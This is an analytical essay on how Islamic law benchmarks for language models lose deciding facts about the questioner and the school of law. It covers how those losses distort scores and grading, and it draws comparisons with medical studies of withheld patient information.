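Excluding a benchmark's training files doesn't rule out memorisation. *Jais 2* reports using no training data from the four Islamic benchmarks on which the model was tested, including QIAS. A model developed under the same policy could still have been trained on the original fatwas from IslamWeb. Some competitors also train their models on IslamWeb material by design, since *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* describes the training and test questions as coming from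 the same IslamWeb corpus.

A system with web search can find the original page, read the questioner's circumstances and give the matching ruling without having to remember any of it. This is a sensible way to research a question, but those circumstances belong to the person who wrote to the website years ago, who may have little in common with the person now using the system.

### Wrong marks and wrong lessons

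The accuracy limit describes the average effect on a score. The individual marks can go wrong in ways that the average hides.

A model that has learned a false rule can still get full marks. Suppose it has learned that fasting places no restrictions on affection between spouses. It answers yes to the question about embracing, and if the item came from an old man's fatwa, the scorer marks it correct. A model that has learned the correct rule and answers as if the man is old gets the same mark. The item can't distinguish between the two models, although the first would give the wrong answer to any young man who asked.

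A model can lose marks for asking for a missing fact, which is what a mufti should do. In the table, the system that asks finishes 18 points behind the best guesser, whose answers don't depend on the questioner. A developer who picks a model by its score will choose the guesser, and training a model to raise that score will discourage it from asking. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in IslamicFaithQA's single reference answers.

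Two items can also contradict each other. If the builder uses fatwas given to both an old man and a young man, the test will contain the same short question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A consistent model will get exactly one right. The contradiction is easy to spot, and an editor who sees it should realise that a fact is missing. But if a program removes duplicate questions first, it will probably delete one of the two, and the remaining answer will look like the settled rule.

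The most serious damage happens when developers train models on such items. A mufti might tell a starving traveller to eat an animal that died by itself. Without the traveller's details, this becomes "May a Muslim eat an animal that died by itself? Yes." A good model would lose one mark on this item in a test, but training on it teaches a model to give the same permission to people who have other food. One bad example among thousands may have no effect, but many could. An editor who checks the item only against the published answer won't find a mistake, because the mufti's ruling was correct for the traveller.

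### Putting context back

Experiments on ordinary chatbot questions show how much missing context can change an evaluation. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 questions from five datasets used to compare models. Their example of a question without enough context is "Is coffee good for you?", because the answer may differ for someone with high blood pressure. GPT-4o classified about 18% of the questions as lacking information essential for an answer. Many more were open-ended.

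Three language models all classified 1,881 of the questions as needing more context. For each of these, the researchers had a model write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". They picked one consistent set of answers to represent an imaginary user. In a sample of 154 questions, 251 people rated about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

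The researchers compared three pairs of models in three ways. In the usual method, neither the models nor the judges saw any context. In the second, only the judges saw context about an imaginary user. In the third, the models saw it too. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair and method, and five language models also judged the replies.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model won. The remainder were ties.

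| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
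| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

The middle comparison is the most informative about judging, because the models' replies are the same as in the first and only the judges' knowledge has changed. The model judges changed their preference in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama were almost tied at first. The human judges kept their preferences in all three. They reversed two of them once the models also had the context, but the models were then writing different replies, so part of that reversal reflects how well each model uses context.

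Model judges seem more sensitive than people to facts about the user. Free-text fatwa tests such as SAHM use model judges, so losing those facts could affect their rankings more than it would if a panel of scholars did the scoring. The human results come from fairly small samples, and differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

Context also made the judges agree more. For Claude and Llama, agreement among people rose from 66% to 75% when everyone had the context. The other increases among people were smaller and not statistically significant. Agreement among the model judges rose significantly in every comparison, by between about 3 and 11 points. Human and model judges both cited style, length or formatting less often, by 5 to 7 points, and paid more attention to whether the reply was relevant and correct. A judge who doesn't know what the user needs probably falls back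 on how well the reply reads. In a fatwa test, such a judge could reward a polished answer that doesn't fit the questioner's circumstances.

Malaviya and colleagues also tested which users a model's answers suit best when a question doesn't identify the user. They had GPT-4o answer questions without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults best. They also suited people with a basic knowledge of the subject better than experts.

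This finding is tentative. People's ratings of replies to 75 of the questions correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. It is also unclear what kind of questioner models would assume by default in Islamic law. On disputed points of inheritance, they defaulted to the majority opinion, which suggests that they may assume a questioner who follows it. The coffee questions don't establish that models also assume a young, well-off man in fasting questions.

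Supplying the context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. GPT-4o adapted its replies better to some users than to others, with particularly large differences by gender and age group, either of which can decide a fatwa. Gemini made a similar mistake on the inheritance question that named the Maliki school.

Inventing users was necessary here because the original questions included no information about who had asked them. A fatwa archive often includes the real questioner's circumstances, so a test builder can usually restore the context by copying it from the text instead of inventing it.

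### Withholding facts about patients

Medical researchers have studied the problem more directly by taking complete patient records and hiding parts of them. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used exam questions that describe a patient and offer four possible answers. They gave models the whole description, or only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, or nothing except the question and options.

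| Model | Whole description | Age, sex and main complaint | Question and options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 84.7% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% |

Both models are old, but the pattern matters more here than the scores. With only the basic facts, the better model lost 26 points and the other lost 10. The better model presumably lost more because it had the medical knowledge to make good use of the details. If the same is true of fatwa tests, missing facts will hide some of the advantage of the models that know the most law.

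Li and colleagues also estimated the accuracy limit by having the model name the option it considered most common in general, whatever the patient's details. Choosing that option every time would have been right for 33.7% of the questions. This isn't a true limit, because it depends on the model's beliefs about what is common rather than on counts of real cases. The model chose that option half the time when it had no patient information and 43.4% of the time when it had the full description.

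Llama's score of 46.3% without any patient details is harder to explain, since random guessing would score 25%. Some options may be unlikely for any patient, or the wording of the question may help. The model may also have seen the exam questions in training, as with the memoriser above. We can't tell from these results which of these explanations apply.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a test of six models on medical questions with and without their images. Models with similar scores on the complete questions had very different scores without the images. Two models with the same score on a fatwa test might likewise differ greatly in how much they depend on the questioner's details.

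When Li and colleagues let models ask the patient for more information, in most cases none of them asked anything. On average, the models did 11.3% worse, in relative terms, than when they simply answered from the same basic facts. GPT-3.5 fell from 45.6% to 42.2%. It repeated itself and asked questions whose answers weren't in the record. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, it did better than it had without asking. Al-Nawawi advised rewriting the question to include the new facts before answering, and this seems to work for language models too.

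In a more elaborate version, the model rated its confidence, explained the rating and asked another question if it wasn't sure enough. This closed about half the gap between its performance with the basic facts and with the whole description, so knowing when to ask seems to be a separate skill from knowing the subject.

The models' reluctance may be partly due to a failure to detect when a sentence leaves something open. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, tested this with 2,123 pairs of sentences such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". When the prompt raised the issue, the best model, Mistral 7B, identified the less specific sentence in 74% of comparisons. Without such a prompt, the models tended to interpret the vague sentence as if it were the specific one. The models were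 small by today's standards, and most had not been trained to follow instructions.

Some missing facts lower a model's accuracy much more than others. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) hid one kind of information at a time from Llama 3.3 70B, using 469 patient cases. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without scans, but by only about 7 without the symptoms or the physical examination. The number of details removed from a fatwa would therefore be a poor measure of the effect on accuracy. The name of the questioner's city might make no difference in one case and decide the ruling in another.

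Their system chooses its questions using the same idea of uncertainty as the 0.97 bits above. It assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, estimates how much each question would reduce the uncertainty, and asks the most useful one. On one set of cases with the scans hidden, this raised accuracy by 23.7 points over answering immediately. A version that asked questions without this calculation gained less than one point. With laboratory results hidden, the gains were 11.5 points with the calculation and less than two without it. A similar system for fatwas could list the possible rulings and ask about the fact that best separates them, but it would need information about which facts matter in each school.

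Newer models handle missing information better, but they still sometimes answer overconfidently. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A good reply would mention the gap, ask about it or express suitable uncertainty. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overconfident reply in 6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. When three models from other companies judged GPT-5.5, its rate of overconfident replies rose to 30%.

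Even these figures may be too low. Two independent doctors checked a sample of 50 replies. One found 52% acceptable and the other 70%. The four model judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same replies. The sample is small and the doctors disagreed fairly often, but all four model judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter doctor.

Afrasyab also checked whether the deletions had removed anything important, and found that 14 of 33 shortened messages could still be answered. In a separate test on exam questions with the patient's description removed, the models still picked a medical answer 10% to 20% of the time, even though they could choose "There is not enough information". On another set of exam questions, this rose to between 86% and 92%, because those questions were short and many could be answered without the removed text. A researcher who deletes details from fatwas would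 need a jurist to check whether each question can still be answered. Otherwise, a model could lose marks for correctly answering a question such as when the dawn prayer begins.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026) tests a wider choice, in which a model with incomplete evidence about a patient can decide, ask for more of the evidence or defer. A mufti can similarly rule, ask the questioner for more details or decline to answer.

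### From patients to questioners

These results would plausibly carry over to fatwas. Patients and questioners both describe their own situations, often without knowing which details matter, and doctors and muftis both have to decide whether they have heard enough. Both fields also have tests with one correct answer per question. The accuracy limit applies whatever the subject, because it follows from hiding a fact that changes the answer.

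The size of the effect could be very different, though, because Li and colleagues hid almost everything about the patient, while SAHM's cleaning instructions probably remove only a little from most questions. The exam questions also came from professionals who included the details needed to answer them. A questioner on IslamWeb may have left out the deciding fact, in which case restoring the full text wouldn't help.

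In medicine, a laboratory result usually makes one diagnosis more likely and another less likely, so losing it leaves a doctor with weaker evidence. In law, a single fact can change the ruling completely, as the worshippers' ability to stand did in ibn Uthaymin's fatwa. Missing facts might therefore matter more than in medicine for fatwas that depend on them, and not at all for the many that don't.

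None of these experiments used fatwas, so they can't show how large the loss is for any Islamic test. Researchers could measure it fairly simply by giving the same models both the full question from the archive and the shortened one from the test, then having jurists judge both sets of answers. They would need to include fatwas published after the models' training ended, because a model might answer both versions of an older question equally well by reproducing the mufti's answer from its training data.

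## When the school of law is the missing fact

Test builders rarely record a questioner's age, health or intentions, but FiqhQA, IslamicMMLU and IslamicLegalBench all record the school of law for at least some of their questions. Of the facts that decide an answer, the school is the easiest to add, because there are only a few schools, their books state their positions, and naming one takes a few words.

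### Praying for someone who died abroad

A man in Manchester hears that his uncle has died in Lahore and that the family there has already buried him. He asks whether he may perform the funeral prayer in Manchester, without the body. *Sacred or Synthetic?* reprints the schools' positions. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that Islamic law doesn't prescribe such a prayer, and the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it does.

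Both sides accept that the Prophet prayed for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died in his own country. The Hanafis and Malikis treat this as a privilege of the Prophet alone. The Shafi'is and Hanbalis reply that anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence for it.

Of the uncle's and nephew's circumstances, only the school the nephew follows determines which of these answers applies. Suppose a test builder wrote "What is the ruling on the funeral prayer for an absent person?" and kept one school's answer, picked at random, as the reference. A model that gave a single ruling would have an even chance of matching it.

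### FiqhQA: one question, four reference answers

FiqhQA keeps the answers of all four schools. It has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English with four reference answers, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The researchers extracted the rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia, which sets out the schools' positions topic by topic. The rulings cover prayer, fasting, purification, alms, pilgrimage, and marriage and divorce.

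GPT-4o turned each ruling into a question-and-answer pair, and native Arabic speakers checked the pairs. GPT-4o then translated them into English, and annotators checked the translations. The team rewrote several questions whose original wording allowed overly broad answers.

The encyclopedia's rulings did not answer anyone's personal questions, so there were no questioner's circumstances to remove. The researchers chose rulings over fatwas because fatwas are more specific and depend more on context. FiqhQA is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a model can apply the school it is given, but we can learn little from it about the other deciding facts.

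The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models.

| Model | Language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 | 28 |
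| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 | 26 |

The other three models averaged 24% or less in English and under 10% in Arabic. All six are old now, so the differences between schools and languages are more interesting than the totals.

The lower Arabic scores are surprising, since the encyclopedia is in Arabic. Most of GPT-4o's drop came from answers that were partly correct instead of fully correct. Its share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%, and Fanar's fell from 26% to 24%. Human annotators agreed with each other less about the Arabic replies, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

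In English, GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi questions than on questions from the other schools. The researchers suspect that it saw more Hanafi material in training, and they mention a website that sorts its answers by school (also called IslamQA, but separate from al-Munajjid's site). They also acknowledge that they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries. The reference answers for the other schools may therefore contain more errors, which would lower the scores for those schools. But such errors should lower the Arabic scores too, and GPT-4o's Arabic scores hardly differ between schools, so the training data seems the more likely explanation.

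The researchers write that Gemini didn't show this disparity, but its English scores range from 34% to 50%, nearly as widely as GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o wrote and translated the pairs, judged the replies, and got the highest score. *IslamicMMLU* criticises FiqhQA for this kind of circularity. The criticism is only partly fair, because the rulings came from an encyclopedia and people checked the pairs, but it is a good reason to give little weight to GPT-4o's five-point lead.

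### Telling models to admit ignorance

For the abstention experiment, the FiqhQA researchers used a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language, and the three best models. They told the models to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and warned that the models would otherwise "go to jail". A stricter prompt added that the user would also be imprisoned and fined for a mistake.

In Arabic, Gemini declined to answer 90% of the questions with either the milder or the stricter warning. With the milder one, about 9% of its replies were correct and 1% were wrong. With the stricter one, Fanar declined 84% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 38% and got 30% wrong.

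The English results were very different. With the milder warning, GPT-4o never declined and got about 45% wrong. Gemini declined 20% and got 40% wrong, and Fanar declined 25% and got 48% wrong. If anything, the stricter warning made Fanar decline less often, with only 4% declined and 54% wrong. These figures are rough because each answer counts for about two percentage points and Gemini's published English shares add up to 105%.

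*Sacred or Synthetic?* praises Gemini and Fanar for their caution. But when given no warning, Gemini answered only 23% of the Arabic questions completely wrong. When warned, it declined 90%, so it must have withheld many answers that would have been at least partly correct. If a model declines nearly every question in one language and few in another, its refusals are probably a poor guide to which questions it would get wrong.

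This kind of abstention also differs from noticing that a fact is missing. Every prompt in the experiment named the school, so a model had a reason to decline only if it couldn't state that school's ruling. If the nephew in Manchester hasn't mentioned his school, even a model that can state all four positions on the funeral prayer is missing a fact. He needs to hear both answers or be asked which school he follows, and "I don't know" wouldn't help him. The researchers make a similar point about financial and social questions, where they think a competent system must identify what the question leaves out and ask about it.

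### Questions with four right answers

IslamicMMLU includes 800 questions that deliberately leave out the school. Each question has the form "What is the ruling on…?", and each of its four options gives the position of a different Sunni school without naming it. No option counts as wrong. The purpose is to find out which school a model favours when none is specified. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

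The paper tested 26 models. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi one 32% to 33% of the time. The paper suggests that the Arabic models learned this preference from Gulf training data, and says that the Hanafi school predominates in the Gulf. That explanation is doubtful because official Saudi scholarship leans Hanbali.

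Some of the paper's percentages also contradict its conclusion that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference after correcting for testing 26 models. Claude's chi-squared value, which measures how far the choices depart from an even split, was 16. But GPT-5.1's 35.6% of 800 is about 285 choices, where an even split would give 200. That gives it a chi-squared value of at least 48, no matter how the other choices were divided. The Arabic models' preference would be significant too, with a value of at least 21.

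It is also unclear how well these questions measure a preference for a school. In the printed example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. Only the Hanafi option makes the marriage valid. The other three differ only in wording and detail, such as whether the guardian is "required" or "a pillar" of the contract. A model that always chose the majority ruling would never choose the Hanafi option here, and a model that chose "valid" and "invalid" equally often would choose it half the time. A model could therefore choose the Hanafi option more or less than 25% of the time without preferring any school.

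Many of the 800 questions may have this problem. They come from a collection of rulings on 797 topics, and the four schools are unlikely to hold four different positions on that many topics.

### The same law with the school named

Another 820 IslamicMMLU questions name the school, for example "What is the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer for the five obligatory prayers?" The correct answer is that it is a communal obligation, met if enough people in the community perform it. The wrong options include the Maliki position, that it is recommended, and the Hanbali position, that every individual must do it. Each of these three answers would be right for a follower of the corresponding school, but only one is correct once the question names the school.

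All of these law questions come from one book, a comparison of the four schools by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. Language models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions. A professor of comparative law at al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of them and approved 207. He rejected three, two of which attributed a ruling to the wrong school.

The paper reports accuracy by school on the law questions that it tags with a school, a wider group than the 820. The table lists those scores beside what is known about each model's choices when no school was named.

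| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | When no school is named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 87.1% | Chooses almost evenly |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 84.3% | Chooses Hanbali 35.6% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 79.2% | Uneven; the paper gives no shares in its text |

Gemini is about equally accurate on each school's rules. But if a Maliki asks a question without naming his school, and Gemini has to pick one option, it will pick the Maliki one only about a quarter of the time. For him, a perfectly balanced model is not much better than a biased one. The paper treats balance as a kind of fairness. Balance may be fair to the schools, but a person who wants to follow one of them consistently needs a model that has been told which one.

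Naming the school doesn't remove every error. *IslamicMMLU* lists confusion between schools among the common mistakes, with models giving another school's ruling even when the question specified one.

An Islamic assistant whose developers tried to avoid favouring a school has since shown a preference on the same test. *Ansari*, by Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), describes the assistant, which searches the Qur'an, hadith collections and a legal encyclopedia before it answers. Its instructions require it to present the main positions and not to declare one legitimate position definitively correct. It led the IslamicMMLU leaderboard in May 2026 with an average of 94.2%, but it favoured the Shafi'i school on questions that didn't name a school. Kadous and colleagues take this as a sign that even a system built to respect disagreement has a measurable preference. But models taking the test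 may reply only with a letter, so Ansari couldn't present the main positions as instructed. The result doesn't show that it would leave out the other schools' views when answering a real user.

### Naming the book as well

IslamicLegalBench gives models much more information about the source. It supplies the book's title, author, school and period, and often a page number, so a model rarely has to guess which school's law to apply. Besides the four Sunni schools, it covers Twelver and Zaydi Shia law and the Zahiri school, a small literalist tradition.

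The models still did fairly badly. *IslamicLegalBench* reports a best score of 67.65% correct, by GPT-5 with a few worked examples in the prompt. When models had to list the exact conditions that a book sets for a contract, no score was above 56%. A label tells a model which school's rule to give, but the model still has to know the rule. (Many of the items, such as whether a named book discusses a topic, test knowledge of books more than of law.)

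The researchers also wrote 51 questions with a false premise. One calls a well-known Hanafi book a major Maliki work and asks how it exemplifies Maliki methods. Another says that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a type of advance-payment sale, when the book lists six. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted about 8% of the false premises, and GPT-5 accepted 18%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 86%. According to the abstract, six models accepted more than 40%, but the detailed results show only five. The same team later tested Ansari, which accepted about 4%.

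Adding the wrong school label to a test question gives it a false premise. A weak model is likely to answer as if the label were correct, while a strong one may point out the error and be marked wrong.

### Archives that mix schools

The three tests above could specify the school because their builders worked from law books. Builders who collect fatwas from several websites usually can't specify it. Elbadry and colleagues, for example, pooled fatwas from 13 sites for SAHM without labelling the school or keeping most of the scholars' names.

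Using a single archive would avoid mixing schools, but it would make one body's views look like Islamic law in general. *IslamicLegalBench* warns that fatwa datasets from a single source risk creating a "legal monoculture". Pooling the archives reduces that risk only if readers can tell which body issued each fatwa.

Suppose a pooled test had ten questions about the funeral prayer for an absent person, eight from muftis who allow it and two from muftis who don't. A model that always said yes would score 80%, and one that always said no would score 20%. Each would be correctly stating the position of two Sunni schools. The difference in their scores would reflect only how many fatwas the test's builder took from each website.

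Inferring the school from the website's country can produce wrong labels. The Hanafi school requires zakat on gold jewellery that a woman wears, and the other three generally don't. Ibn Baz and ibn Uthaymin both came from the Hanbali tradition, yet both held that zakat is due on it. If a builder labelled their fatwas "Hanbali" because the sites are Saudi, a model that gave the standard Hanbali position would be marked wrong. The name of the mufti or issuing body is a safer label because it comes from the record and doesn't require anyone to guess the reasoning behind the fatwa.

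Elbadry and colleagues anticipate the objection that schools differ. They write that SAHM tests whether an answer is faithful to its source, under the assumptions stated there, and that they don't intend it to settle disputes between schools. This aim is reasonable, and a test can meet it by supplying the passage or naming the book.

But a model can be faithful to a source only if the input identifies that source, and SAHM's questions rarely name the scholar. The input presumably doesn't include the web address either. When the schools disagree, this defence is also hard to reconcile with the rule that each multiple-choice question must be answerable without the original fatwa, because only the original makes one answer better than another.

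The defence works better for the multiple-choice items than for the free-text ones. The wrong options are supposed to be common misconceptions, and reviewers had to reject any item with more than one potentially correct answer. If they did this well, no wrong option is another school's ruling, and a model can find the right answer without knowing the source. The free-text version has no options to narrow the choice, so a model that gives the Hanafi ruling on jewellery may lose marks if the fatwa follows the majority.

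Omitting the school may not lower scores much on average, though. Gemini 3 Flash's high score on the free-text items would be difficult to reach if many reference answers depended on an unstated school. But the judge may have been lenient, and the model may have learned the Saudi muftis' views from the same websites. Models also tended to write about 300 words, while the human fatwas had about 50. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the extra length as uncertainty, but some of it could come from answers that cover several schools in case one applies. Adding the issuing body's name to each question and seeing which scores change would test this directly.

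### What the label leaves open

Knowing the questioner's school of law resolves disagreements between schools but does little to resolve other questions. One IslamicMMLU question is about the Shafi'i exception to the rule that writing on a grave is disliked. The answer is that writing a scholar's name on his grave is recommended. If a Shafi'i asked whether he could put his father's name on the grave, a test item labeled "Shafi'i" would still lack the deciding fact, which is whether his father was a scholar.

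Travel is a similar case. The schools disagree about whether a traveller must shorten his prayers or merely may, and the Hanafi school says he must. But the ruling for a Hanafi visiting his parents in another city also depends on how long he intends to stay, because his school counts anyone who plans to stay for fifteen days or more as a resident, who prays in full.

A mufti also can't infer a questioner's hardship or local custom from the school of law. He may know that an elderly worshipper is Hanbali without knowing whether the worshipper can stand, or that a man is Maliki without knowing what people in the man's town mean by "meat" when they swear an oath.

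## How graders treat conditional answers and requests for facts

When a question leaves out a fact that determines the ruling, a language model can answer for each possible case or ask for the fact, as a mufti would. Whether it gets any credit depends on the test's scoring rules.

### Four replies to one question

Take the shortened version of ibn Uthaymin's fatwa, "May a worshipper recite part of al-Fatiha sitting down?", with the reference answer "Yes, there is no harm in it." A model could reply in any of these ways:

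- Reference ruling: "Yes, there is no harm in it."
- Opposite ruling: "No, it is forbidden and his prayer is void."
- Conditional answer: "If he is too weak to get up in time, yes. If he sits out of laziness, no, and his prayer is void."
- Clarifying question: "Is he able to stand?"

Only the conditional answer gives both of ibn Uthaymin's rulings. The table shows how each reply would probably be graded under the published rules of SAHM and IslamicFaithQA. These are predictions, because neither benchmark includes the item. "Rule" means that the published instructions settle the outcome or include a very similar example. "Inferred" means that the outcome depends on how a judge would read the instructions.

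| Reply | SAHM, multiple choice | IslamicFaithQA | SAHM, free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ruling | Correct (rule) | Correct (rule) | About 10 (inferred) |
| Opposite ruling | Incorrect (rule) | Incorrect (rule) | About 2 (inferred) |
| Conditional answer | Depends on which option it names first (inferred) | Probably incorrect (inferred) | 5 to 10 (inferred) |
| Clarifying question | Incorrect (rule) | Not attempted (rule) | 1 to 3 (inferred) |

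### Multiple choice

If a model answers one of SAHM's multiple-choice items with more than a letter, a program searches the reply for the first option named. Elbadry and colleagues write, "Outputs that do not contain a valid option after normalization are marked incorrect." A clarifying question that names no option therefore gets the same score as a wrong ruling.

The score for a conditional answer would depend partly on its wording. Suppose option A is "permitted", option B is "forbidden", and the correct answer is A. A model that replies "A if he is too weak to stand, B if he is lazy" gets full marks because A comes first. If it puts the lazy man first, it gets zero for the same legal content. A conditional answer without option letters also gets zero.

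Conditional answers and requests for facts are probably rare, since most models will return a letter when told to. But the letter alone doesn't show whether the model knew the condition. A test builder can avoid this problem by putting the missing fact into an option, such as "permitted for someone too weak to stand". Some SAHM items may well do this, because the reviewers had to check that the conditions were kept.

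### IslamicFaithQA's three labels

GPT-4.1 grades answers to IslamicFaithQA questions. Its instructions closely follow those for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The examples in the instructions are about Barack Obama's children, a television series and similar topics, and none is about Islamic law.

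A reply is correct if it contains the important information in the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if "a factual statement in the answer contradicts the gold target", even with some hedging. It is not attempted if it lacks the reference answer but doesn't contradict it. One example of "not attempted" is "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about", so a reply that asks "Is he able to stand?" should get the same label.

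The conditional answer is harder to classify. It contains the "yes" of the reference answer, and the instructions allow hedging as long as nothing in the reply is wrong. But it also contains a "no", which a judge would probably treat as a contradiction if the reference answer is only "yes". The closest example in the instructions is a reply that Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, which is graded as incorrect.

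The conditional answer differs from the guesses about Obama's daughters because both of its halves are right, for different worshippers, while at most one of the guesses can be right. The judge can't use the reference answer to check that both halves are right, because the test builder removed one of them.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that the original grader graded replies of this general kind inconsistently. They had it grade each reply ten times and examined those whose grades varied most. Several were hedges or partial refusals. In one, a model couldn't find a Colombian footballer and suggested that the user supply his team or position. Haas and colleagues changed the rules so that a reply listing several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. Under the new rules, the conditional answer would probably move from incorrect to not attempted.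 Bhatia and colleagues cite this work but use the older rule.

Keeping the condition in the reference answer might not fix the problem. When the reference contains extra information, the instructions require only the part that the question asks for. In the example given, a television episode has both a number and a title, and either is acceptable. A judge could apply the same rule to "Yes, if he is too weak to get up in time" and accept a bare "yes".

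### What the percentage correct leaves out

Bhatia and colleagues use the percentage of correct replies as their main figure, so a clarifying question and a wrong ruling both count as zero. They also publish all three labels, which makes other calculations possible. The table averages their Arabic and English results for five models, and its last two columns are calculated from those averages.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted | Correct minus incorrect |
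|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.05% | 25.85% | 26.10% | 65% | 22.20 |
| ALLaM-7B | 37.75% | 58.30% | 3.95% | 39% | −20.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.55% | 24.90% | 53.55% | 46% | −3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.40% | 60.70% | 19.90% | 24% | −41.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.00% | 8.35% | 76.65% | 64% | 6.65 |

Llama-3.1-8B beats Qwen3-14B on the main measure, although it gave about seven times as many wrong answers. If the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, Qwen would rank second of these five models and Llama last.

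This doesn't necessarily make Qwen a careful model. Some Qwen models reason at length and may have hit the output limit before answering. Bhatia and colleagues don't separate unfinished replies from refusals or clarifying questions, so we can't tell from the labels whether any model asked for a missing fact.

The best result in the paper was 57.30%, from Fanar-2-27B with tools for searching the Qur'an repeatedly before answering. Bhatia and colleagues also examined 36 questions on which repeated searching succeeded after a single search had failed, including 24 on which the model had previously given no answer. All four tools search or read the Qur'an, and none lets the model ask the user a question. They can help a model find a verse it lacks, but not a missing detail of the case, such as why a man is sitting.

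Bhatia and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 200 items, half in Arabic and half in English. The judge and the annotators agreed on 79% of the items and disagreed on about 42. The annotators didn't agree especially well with each other either, with a kappa of 0.51. Bhatia and colleagues don't report which labels were involved in the disagreements, so it is unclear whether conditional answers contributed to them.

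Wei and colleagues had a far better result with SimpleQA, disagreeing with the grader on only two of the 300 graded replies they read. The comparison is rough, because they used a different judge model and seem to have checked existing grades instead of labelling the replies independently. But much of the difference is probably due to the questions, which ask for facts few people would dispute, such as which television station first showed a particular series.

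One printed IslamicFaithQA question is about the main objective of training oneself to love doing good in Islam. The reference answer is true happiness, through inner peace and fulfilment. The answer from the model AceGPT instead listed forming good habits, improving one's character, earning rewards and contributing to society, and the judge marked it incorrect. Bhatia and colleagues present this as a subtle error that the benchmark caught, but it looks more like one of several reasonable answers. It also barely contradicts the reference, and the rules call for "not attempted" in that case.

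Scores can be used to train models as well as rank them. Bhatia and colleagues trained three models using another judge's scores as a reward, and average accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that the training encouraged short answers with "fewer risky additions". In a fatwa, however, an addition may be a condition that the answer needs in order to be correct.

### SAHM's ten points

SAHM's free-text judge has more room to recognise a partly correct reply. It divides ten points as follows:

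| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Core ruling, with its main justification | 4 |
| Conditions and exceptions | 2 |
| Legal and factual accuracy | 2 |
| Clarity of the Arabic | 1 |
| Directness and suitable form | 1 |

The judge also answers six yes-or-no questions, including whether the reply omits critical conditions and whether it avoids giving a clear ruling. The rubric doesn't specify a deduction for any of these answers, and Elbadry and colleagues don't report how often the judge answered yes.

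Suppose the reference answer keeps both of ibn Uthaymin's rulings, and a model replies only that there is no harm in reciting while seated, with the right justification. The reply would lose the 2 points for conditions but could still score 8 out of 10, even though a man who sits out of laziness could follow it and end up with a void prayer. A strict judge might deduct more for accuracy, since the rubric includes a warning against misleading generalisations, or for stating only half of the core ruling, but these deductions are at the judge's discretion.

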